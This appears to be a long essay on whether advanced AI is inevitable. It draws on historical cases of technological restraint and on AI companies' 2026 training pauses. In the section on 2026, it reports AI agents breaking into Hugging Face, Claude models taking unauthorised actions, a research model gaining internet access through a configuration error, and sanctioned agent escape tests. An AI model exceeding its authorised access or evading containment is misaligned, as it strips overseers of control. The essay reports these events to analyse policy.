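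Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that a country like Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, does not choose its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly, which can loosen the constraint. He thinks the constraint still exists, because warnings about losing ground to an adversary can sway politicians in almost any country. He also gave a British example of economic pressure. Britain long kept small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy, but it moved towards a national grid when doing without one became too expensive.

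Competition favours technologies that benefit the people who adopt them. Controllable AI does this, but a superintelligence that escaped its developer's control would, once it had escaped, harm the developer along with everyone else. Competition could still push a company to build one by mistake if each step towards it was profitable and the danger became apparent only at the end. Dafoe's thesis allowed for something similar, placing environmental selection above military and economic selection because a civilisation can beat all its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on. His mechanism therefore makes highly capable AI likely, but for uncontrollable AI it gives only a reason to worry that competitors will take the risk.

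### Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns as a case study of what happens when a society goes against the demands of competition. The shoguns were military rulers who governed Japan from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. By his account, the country went without guns until Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with his steamships.

The story that Japan gave up the gun comes largely from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Enomoto (2018) reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have dismissed the story as lacking evidence. Villagers in Tokugawa Japan owned many guns, which they used for hunting and to protect crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a large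 rebellion in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 firearms from surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year.

These guns seldom killed people, mainly because of how the Japanese governed themselves. The shoguns punished private violence harshly. Lords and villagers seem to have had an unwritten understanding not to shoot at each other, and villages decided who could be trusted with a gun. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish.

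Gunmaking did decline steeply, but historians disagree about why. Some think peace left few buyers. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021) quotes a dissenter, Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. His view has some support, since from 1607 the shogunate restricted authorised gunmaking to one town, and it later paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made any guns. Both explanations may be partly true, because a government can more easily suppress an industry that has already lost most of its customers.

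Perry's ships moved against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted a future bombardment to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending with the Meiji Restoration and a government determined to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe's main point holds whether or not Japan had guns, because old matchlocks were no match for steam-powered warships.

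Even so, the case proves less than he wanted it to. He meant it to show a society that defied competition and eventually lost, but Japan faced hardly any competition for most of the period. It had no serious civil war after the 1630s and kept largely to itself on islands that were hard to invade. Military technology stood still because few people needed it to improve. The case is still good evidence that such a pause ends when a stronger rival appears, but poor evidence about whether a society under constant pressure from rivals, as countries and companies developing AI are, can hold back a useful technology.

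### Why close-up studies find choice

Dafoe's view put him at odds with much of his field. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force that drives society along. The next generation of scholars, known as social constructivists, objected that anyone who looks closely at an invention sees no such force, only people with interests and ideas arguing about what to build. They emphasise the dead ends and competing visions in the history of every invention. They often cite the bicycle, because people rode draisines and penny-farthings for decades before the "safety bicycle" of 1885. A determinist will point out that we have ridden much the same design ever since.

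When Dafoe started his doctorate at Cornell, a centre of this approach, he learned that "technological determinism" was a critic's term for a position that nobody serious held. For his 2015 paper he reviewed 60 works, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase in each of three leading journals. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers who study inventors and their daily decisions tend to conclude that choices matter, while those who study change over centuries tend to conclude that structure matters.

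Dafoe explains the pattern by how often competition becomes visible. Any thousand-year period includes a war somewhere. A researcher who spends a year with a team of engineers will probably not see one, and if the engineers worry about national strength, she may attribute that to ideology. Dafoe concludes that each side is right about the scale it studies, and he draws a comparison with the tides, which nobody could discover by studying ripples.

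Taking the long view also has a drawback, though, because historians who do so mostly record the states and machines that survived and treat delays as details. A historian of the next thousand years might not notice whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2045, but the difference would matter to the people working on how to control it. The evidence for determinism is strongest over periods so long that the differences people care about are too small to see.

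Constructivists also object to determinism on political grounds. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars widely recognise its "antidemocratic slant". That may be a good reason to dislike the theory, but a theory can have unwelcome effects and still be true.

### How far early choices reach

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He thought a tiny early change would have made evolution turn out completely differently. Whether the same is true of technology depends on its path dependence, the degree to which early events and choices determine which technologies come later.

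One reason to think technology could have developed very differently is the number of possible inventions. Inventors mostly combine things that already exist. A list of 20 components allows about a million combinations, and a list of 40 allows about a trillion, so people can have tried only a tiny fraction. The combinations that people happen to try early attract money and skilled workers, and the resulting improvements attract more money. Dafoe gives the example of American cities, where building around the car, with everything far apart, made it hard to add dense centres for pedestrians later.

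But most of those trillion combinations are useless, and the useful ones may be few. People can also discover the same regularity in nature by many routes, and unlike evolution they can look ahead. So path dependence is probably strong for the timing, sequence and details of technologies, and weaker for the major paradigms. If history ran again, people would very likely still build computers eventually, but the first one would very likely come in a different decade or run a different kind of program.

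Dafoe is more sceptical. He thinks many claims of path dependence are overstated, including the claim that electric cars would have won if people had invested in them early. Wiblin suggests a middle position, that early investment might have brought electric cars five or ten years sooner. Dafoe argues that a breakthrough in AI can only come so early or so late. The basic ideas for training neural networks existed long before they were of much use, because computing power was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any PhD student could experiment, so somebody was bound to make the breakthrough before long.

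Drago reads the same history as a series of choices. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It released ChatGPT even though most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer.

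Dafoe's argument is convincing for the early limit, since no decision could have produced GPT-4 on the computers of 1990. It is less convincing for the late limit, where it assumes that many people can afford to try. That is true of a new idea that a student can test, but training a frontier model takes far more money and chips than any student has. If only a handful of organisations can do it, they or the governments that regulate them could move the date by more than Dafoe's argument suggests. Barnett and colleagues seem to agree that the date can move, because they urge their readers to hasten automation.

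### Could anything count against the argument?

Drago's most serious objection is that the Mechanize argument can explain any outcome. Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously when their time comes, but when they discuss technologies that people have held back, they narrow the claim to those with an overwhelming advantage. Any technology that people develop then confirms the theory, and any that they don't can be dismissed as having too small an advantage. For example, Barnett and colleagues say that human cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so its absence tells us little. This is reasonable, but people were once just as sure that cloning would happen. In an essay that Karpf quotes in *the myth of technological inevitability*, the physicist Richard Seed announced that cloning was inevitable and that there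 was "no way you can stop science".

The remedy would be to measure a technology's advantage before the outcome is known. For instance, one could take forecasts made at the time of how much each technology would add to output within ten years, and then see how often people had forgone those with high forecasts. Neither Barnett and colleagues nor Drago does this. Until somebody does, the claim that people always adopt technologies with overwhelming advantages is a plausible generalisation from a few well-known cases.

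Drago also questions whether full automation has no good substitute. Barnett and colleagues say people could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Drago replies that people can *make* a substitute. Solar power was once far too expensive, but subsidies supported it until mass production made it cheap. He thinks AI that helps workers could develop the same way. It has more individual customers than there are firms that want to automate, so its makers would get feedback and improve it faster.

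The analogy is good up to a point. Solar panels and coal plants supply the same product, electricity. An AI tool that needs a worker and an AI agent that doesn't are different products, because an employer who chooses the tool also has to pay the worker. Drago's case also relied on the unreliability of agents in 2025, which gave tools an advantage that shrinks as agents improve. He says he can't guarantee success. His argument about timing is stronger. Workers can pay for tools that keep them competitive only while they still have wages, so tools that arrive before mass automation would have a market that might not exist afterwards. If he is right, whether the tools or mass automation arrives first could affect which one lasts.

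### Which features of AI development are fixed?

"AI is inevitable" could mean that advanced AI will exist, that it will exist by 2030, or that a particular company will build it in a particular way and keep the profits. The evidence for these claims varies widely. The ratings below are rough judgements that assume competition between companies and states continues much as it is.

| Feature | How strongly the evidence suggests it is fixed | Why |
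|---|---|---|
| **Arrival:** whether anyone builds AI that can do most jobs | Fairly strongly | Many separate attempts and a large advantage for whoever succeeds. A binding agreement among the few able to build it would weaken the case. |
| **Date:** when it arrives | Weakly, after a firm earliest date | It can't come before the computing power exists. After that, spending and regulation could move it by years. |
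| **Order:** what arrives before what | Weakly | Prerequisites must come first, but many safeguards and capabilities don't depend on each other. |
| **Design:** how it works | Moderately for the general idea, weakly for the details | The six wartime teams found the same formula but wrote it and used it differently. |
| **Developer:** who builds it first | Weakly | Bell and Gray reached the patent office on the same day. The field is limited to those with enough money and chips. |
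| **Safeguards:** what protections come with it | Weakly, except for those that customers demand | Companies have to make a product that does as it is told. They have less reason to look for dangers that don't yet affect sales. |
| **Distribution:** who gains and who loses | Weakly | It depends heavily on ownership, taxes and political power. |

The row on safeguards draws on a point Dafoe made against his own side. Researchers who were worried about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it also made chatbots useful. Dafoe suggested that without those researchers the market might have produced something similar about two years later. He therefore thinks safety researchers should look for problems that the market would not solve in time, such as an AI system that hides its real aims. Such a problem might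 first appear around the time it becomes dangerous.

Even the founders of Mechanize don't treat the question of how income will be distributed as settled. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett guessed there was about a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. In a later post, Mechanize expects most people to live well anyway, because governments already redistribute income on a massive scale. A theory of invention can't show whether governments would keep doing so once they no longer needed people's work, because that depends on politics.

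The features also affect one another. A two-year delay is worth little if everyone spends it building the same systems more slowly, but much more if researchers use it to solve a problem the market would have left until too late. A change of developer might greatly affect how carefully advanced AI is tested before it arrives, even if it has no effect on the arrival itself.

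## Have people held back powerful technologies, and are they holding back AI?

Barnett and colleagues hold that people end up building any technology with a quick and overwhelming advantage. If so, history should contain very few cases of people passing up large gains. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has looked for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases where someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but left it alone because it would harm others. It excludes technologies that people dropped simply because they did not work.

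The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three of the eight cases in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. The other five are nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, human cloning and encryption.

### Eight technologies

Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country does it. There is too little research to know whether the risks are small, partly because most climate scientists oppose such research and some environmental groups campaign against individual experiments.

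Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power. Italy banned it. In the United States, safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), which summarizes Heninger's findings.

In a vaccine challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The ethics boards that review medical research get blamed if they approve a trial that goes badly, but they get little credit if it goes well and aren't held to account for rejecting a good one.

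In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that states abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors check on member states, though Iraq hid a programme from them in the 1980s and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb.

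The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding it behind a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

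Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and in nearly every refrigerator when two chemists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has joined. The treaty restricts trade with countries outside it and helps poorer countries pay for the switch. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

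Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Thirty years later, there is no credible report of a cloned baby. Many countries forbid the attempt, although the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration.

For most of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. It usually limited exported programs to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using idle computers. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had already released a much stronger program, PGP, for free, and it soon spread abroad. His supporters printed its code as a book because the export rules did not cover books. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

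The table's dollar figures and numbers of lives for geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. They are rough estimates, with tenfold ranges. The other entries are broad judgements.

| Technology | What people gave up | Substitute | Could others detect a breach? | Who had to hold back | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
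| **Geoengineering** | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Cutting emissions, which is slow and costly | Yes, at full scale | Every country able to pay for it | Since 1974, though research revived in 2006 |
| **Nuclear power** | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Easily | Each country by itself | Decades, in some countries |
| **Challenge trials** | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during covid | Ordinary trials, which take longer | Easily | Drug companies and ethics boards | Since 1974, with exceptions |
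| **Nuclear weapons** | Safety from stronger enemies | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Usually | Nearly every state | Since 1970, with several new nuclear states |
| **Biological weapons** | Little for nuclear powers, possibly more for others | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Poorly | Every state | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation |
| **CFCs** | A cheap and convenient product | Other chemicals, within a few years | Yes, in the air itself | Every producing country | Since 1989 |
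| **Human cloning** | Little | Fertility treatment and donors | Poorly | Every country with skilled embryologists | About 30 years |
| **Encryption** | Privacy, secure trade, export sales | None that was as safe | Hardly at all | Every country with good programmers | About a decade |

### Does restraint work only where little is given up?

Several rows fit the claim that people hold back only when they lose little by it. Almost nobody stood to gain much from cloning. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Encryption was extremely useful, and the controls on it failed.

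Geoengineering and challenge trials look like clear exceptions to the claim, since trillions of dollars were at stake. A defender can answer that the decision-makers would not have received that money. A vaccine two months sooner would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have sold about as many doses either way. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation. He can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

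The answer is weaker for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, several times the lower cost estimates. Most of that gain lies in the future, so it isn't very surprising that nobody has started spraying. But research hasn't received the large amount of funding that the expected gain should have attracted by now.

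Nuclear weapons are a better test, because a state that builds them keeps the benefit. South Korea and Taiwan both had powerful enemies close by and started weapons programmes. They had a lot to gain from a bomb, but they depended on the United States for their security and gave up the programmes under US pressure because they had even more to lose by continuing.

The pattern in the table is easier to see with a little algebra. Suppose that a technology would bring a government or company a gain of *b*, that a substitute would bring it *s*, that others would catch it with probability *p*, and that being caught would cost it *c* in sanctions, lost allies or disgrace. Leaving scruples aside, it does better by holding back when

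b − s < p × c

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 100, *s* is 30 and *c* is 100. If the chance of detection is 0.9, the extra gain of 70 from cheating is less than the expected penalty of 90, so holding back is the better choice. If the chance is 0.1, the expected penalty is 10, and cheating is the better choice. Restraint can therefore succeed when it means giving up little, as with CFCs, whose substitute was nearly as good. It can also succeed for other reasons, such as the very high penalty South Korea faced. It failed with the Soviet biologists, who worked where nobody was allowed to look, and with PGP, which anyone with a modem could copy.

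This explanation could become as hard to refute as the one Drago complained about, since one can always say afterwards that the penalty must have been large enough. But one can check some of its terms beforehand, such as whether inspectors have access to a site and whether a substitute is on sale.

Much of the penalty comes from social norms. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had defied the regulator and infected volunteers, it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps ceased to exist. He writes that an oil executive who paid to dim the sun would sound "like a Bond movie villain". But norms vary between countries, as France's many nuclear plants and Italy's ban on nuclear power illustrate. They can also depend on a few people. After the respected climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two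 years.

The number of parties also matters. If each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 86 per cent with three parties and 21 per cent with thirty. In practice the decisions are not independent. One breach gives other parties a reason to follow, which makes large agreements more fragile, while a penalty that all members enforce makes them more stable.

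### When a delay is an achievement

By a strict standard, most of these cases are failures. More countries have nuclear weapons than in 1970, scientists now study geoengineering openly, and encryption is widespread. But few policies last forever, and a long delay can be worth having. If Kennedy's warning had come true, many more governments could have started a nuclear war, during decades when the existing nuclear powers came close to one several times. The effort to prevent this seems to have achieved something, even though North Korea now has a bomb.

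Some delays also prolong themselves. Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and the cost tends to follow a power law:

C(x) = C(1) × x⁻ᵏ

Here *x* is the total number of units built, and *k* measures how fast the makers learn. Each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction were 20 per cent, ten doublings would reduce it to about a tenth of the original cost. Nuclear plants followed such a curve until around 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, and builders lost the chance to learn from them. The expense of the plants gave people another reason not to build more. Korzekwa concludes that limits on using a technology can also hold back its development.

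Delaying a technology can also do harm. Where nuclear plants would have replaced coal, people have died from avoidable air pollution, and Korzekwa considers public support for the present nuclear safety regime gravely mistaken. Past restraint is evidence that people can hold back technologies, though some of those decisions were bad.

### The technologies nobody remembers

Eight cases are not many, and historians are more likely to have heard of technologies that were built. Maas points out that people remember new weapons and broken treaties but mostly forget machines that never got past the drawings. He gives many examples. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon to scatter radioactive material.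 A treaty ended the attempts at weather control that dated from the Vietnam War.

Worry about the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have ended a few of these programmes, though Maas accepts that many others ended over money, technical doubts or quarrels between officials. When people do come across such a case, they tend to assume, sometimes rightly, that the technology could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to develop it.

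Poor records can make restraint look much rarer than it is. Imagine 100 tempting technologies, of which people built 70 and abandoned 30. If historians know about 90 per cent of those built and 20 per cent of those abandoned, they will count 63 built and 6 abandoned. They will conclude that people hold back about 9 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

Nobody knows the real percentages, and some errors go the other way. For years the Soviet Union would have wrongly counted as a success for the ban on biological weapons. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, but he calls the list preliminary and says many entries need much more investigation. His essay includes the Tokugawa ban on firearms, which Enomoto has shown to be largely a legend. It also attributes the decline of early electric cars to the idea that petrol engines were more masculine,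 though the cars' batteries probably contributed too. Other entries are delays that nobody chose. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

The same gap exists for AI. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) note that researchers mostly study systems already in use and see little of the decisions about whether to build a system. A company that quietly drops a dangerous project may leave no trace.

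### Why AI is a harder case

Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint, but he does not expect it to be easy with AI. In his cases, a single government or company found it easiest to give up a technology when development would take a long time, the payoff was uncertain and there were no intermediate products to sell. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or if the public disliked the idea. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they build the next. Those sales fund the work, and the people who decide whether to continue it profit from them.

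AI development is also hard to detect. Neighbours soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear plant, but Korzekwa observes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. He adds that more of the lessons from nuclear power will apply if powerful AI needs large facilities and easily traced equipment.

He also raises a problem that better detection would not remove. A single AI system might endanger the whole world, so one developer who carried on could be enough to do so, as in the invented case of the ten states. Nuclear waste is different because it grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a country that halves its plants roughly halves the problem. Limits on sales might also slow AI development less than they slowed nuclear power, since a company can use a model internally without releasing it.

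At least for now, only a few companies can train the strongest models. That is an advantage in holding back AI, because far fewer parties would have to agree than under the Montreal Protocol.

### What the AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unconditional promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

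By August, the frontier companies had all signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July. According to the blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it asked people to prepare for a possible slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "pacing" the "more anodyne term" and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

The pauses began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI immediately suspended some uses of its strongest models in research. On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that smaller training runs had since resumed while the largest remained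 on hold. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, a September post, that the largest run had restarted on 28 August. It also said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Within two weeks, it disclosed that it had also paused some work after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. It had already resumed most of that work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

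On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time. But each company's proposals depended on the others' cooperation and, to some extent, on government regulation.

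OpenAI soon had to stop again, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. So even an 11-day pause can achieve something, though this one did not resolve every concern. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) added that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had repaired those that affected its production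 safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a release is a different kind of restraint from pausing training, because the company gives up sales but still has the model.

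Anthropic's latest delay is the longest of the training pauses. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei said the company first wanted better protection against theft and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay was still in force in early December.

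### How much a pause costs, and who can check it

In the same passage Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. If nobody else slowed down, Anthropic could delay twice by six weeks before an American rival drew level, and four to eight times before a Chinese one did. This estimate is rough, because delaying one stage of training may delay the finished model by less. Still, it helps explain why a company might readily accept one pause but resist a third.

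Each training pause of 2026 was also shorter than that three-month lead. The pauses show that a company can stop training for days or weeks, despite strong competition and some expense, which is more than someone who thinks competition is irresistible might have predicted. We can't tell from them whether a company would continue a pause after a rival had overtaken it.

A sceptic may doubt that Anthropic gave anything up in its latest delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has done enough. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and their price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day in any case. The blog concedes that the schedule probably did change, because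 Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Amodei describes how one company's caution can spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic spreads its haste in the same way, because a company that races to set an example makes its rivals race too.

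A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, because the laboratory would fall behind without making the world safer. It proposes that frontier laboratories in several countries stop at the same time, subject to effective verification. A joint, verified pause would reduce the gain from carrying on and raise the chance of getting caught, and no pause so far has done either.

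### What governments agreed to

On 29 September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. By 3 December the accord had some deadlines. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop AI.

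President Trump does not want such a limit. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that he told a summit of Pacific leaders on 19 November that his country had to be "very careful" with what he calls superintelligence, or SI, but opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". The companies have asked for rules. Amodei's second essay suggests that Congress make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. It also quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calling the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the cost of such rules and small ones can't.

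The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to almost identical government announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

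An alert channel could help in an emergency, and shared tests might one day help each side judge what the other is building. But a promise about military decisions is hard to check from outside, much as the promise about biological weapons was, and neither country has agreed to slow down. The treaties on CFCs and nuclear weapons gave outsiders a way to discover a breach, which the AI agreements still lack. The auditors due by 31 December will monitor the safety of models. If companies also let them see when each large training run begins and ends, outsiders could for the first time confirm that a pause had taken place.

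## Does believing that AI is inevitable make people less likely to act?

When the biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, each made its proposals depend partly on what the others did. Many citizens and governments would likewise join an effort to restrain AI if they thought enough others would too. If they believe that AI is inevitable, their belief could help make it so. Those who expect an effort to fail stay out of it, which makes it smaller and more likely to fail. Its failure then seems to confirm what they believed.

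Someone who stays at home because she correctly expects nobody else to turn up is not making a mistake in reasoning, unlike someone who accepts the Lazy Argument. But everyone else may be staying at home for the same reason.

### How the belief could make itself true

In a hypothetical case, ten companies can build a risky system, and each will hold back only if it expects at least six of the other nine to hold back too. Each year, every company expects the others to do what they did the year before.

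| Companies that held back last year | Others each of them saw holding back | Others each remaining company saw holding back | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 9 | – | All 10 hold back again |
| **7** | 6 | 7 | All 10 hold back |
| **6** | 5 | 6 | 4 hold back this year, none the year after |
| **3** | 2 | 3 | None hold back |
| **0** | – | 0 | None hold back |

The only stable outcomes are that all ten companies hold back or that none do. In both, every company's expectation is correct and no company wants to change course. The companies want the same things in both outcomes, and only their expectations of one another differ.

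Now suppose that all ten are holding back, and a respected forecaster convinces each of them that the others are about to build. The technology hasn't changed, but all ten build, and the forecaster turns out to be right. A historian would find it hard to distinguish this from a case where the system would have been built anyway. Conversely, if none are holding back, a joint announcement that everyone believes could lead all ten to hold back.

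Restraint can collapse even if the companies aren't certain it will fail, because a moderate loss of confidence in each rival causes a large loss of confidence in the group. If a company thinks each of the other nine has a 70 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the rest, it should put the chance that at least six will hold back at 73 per cent. If it lowers its estimate for each rival to 50 per cent, that chance falls to 25 per cent.

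But expectations affect only the companies whose decision depends on what the others do. If three of the ten were going to build regardless, the other seven could still hold back, since each would see six others doing so. If four were going to build regardless, each of the remaining six would see only five others holding back, which is too few, so they would build too, however hopeful everyone was.

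The belief can also make people more likely to act. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, draws on research into how expectations shape technology. Promising a technology attracts money, skilled workers and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, add that people who believe AI will transform society feel pressure to build it first. So the same belief could encourage an executive who wants to build AI, even if it discourages a campaigner who wants to slow it down.

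### What senators thought possible

Leach (2026) provides some evidence that the belief affects policy in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the testimony into themes and found three recurring assumptions: AI will bring enormous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies building it serve the national interest. Technology companies supplied more witnesses than any other group.

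William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. He mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of those experts, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and testified at the same hearing.

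Leach concludes that the assumption that AI is inevitable directly affected how senators saw their role. Her best evidence is Blumenthal's remark, in which he treats a shortage of law enforcers as unchangeable even though, as a senator, he helps write the laws.

However, the study can't establish that hearing AI called inevitable changed any senator's mind. It is one researcher's reading of what people said, and it has no record of what the senators believed beforehand. Booker also used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally used it at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it from other people in the industry or thought of it himself, since it is a common metaphor.

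Blumenthal also acted despite his doubts about a pause. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would require developers of the most advanced models to have a licence. Leach writes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power, but a licensing body could do both. His belief may have led him to shift his effort from one policy to another rather than give up.

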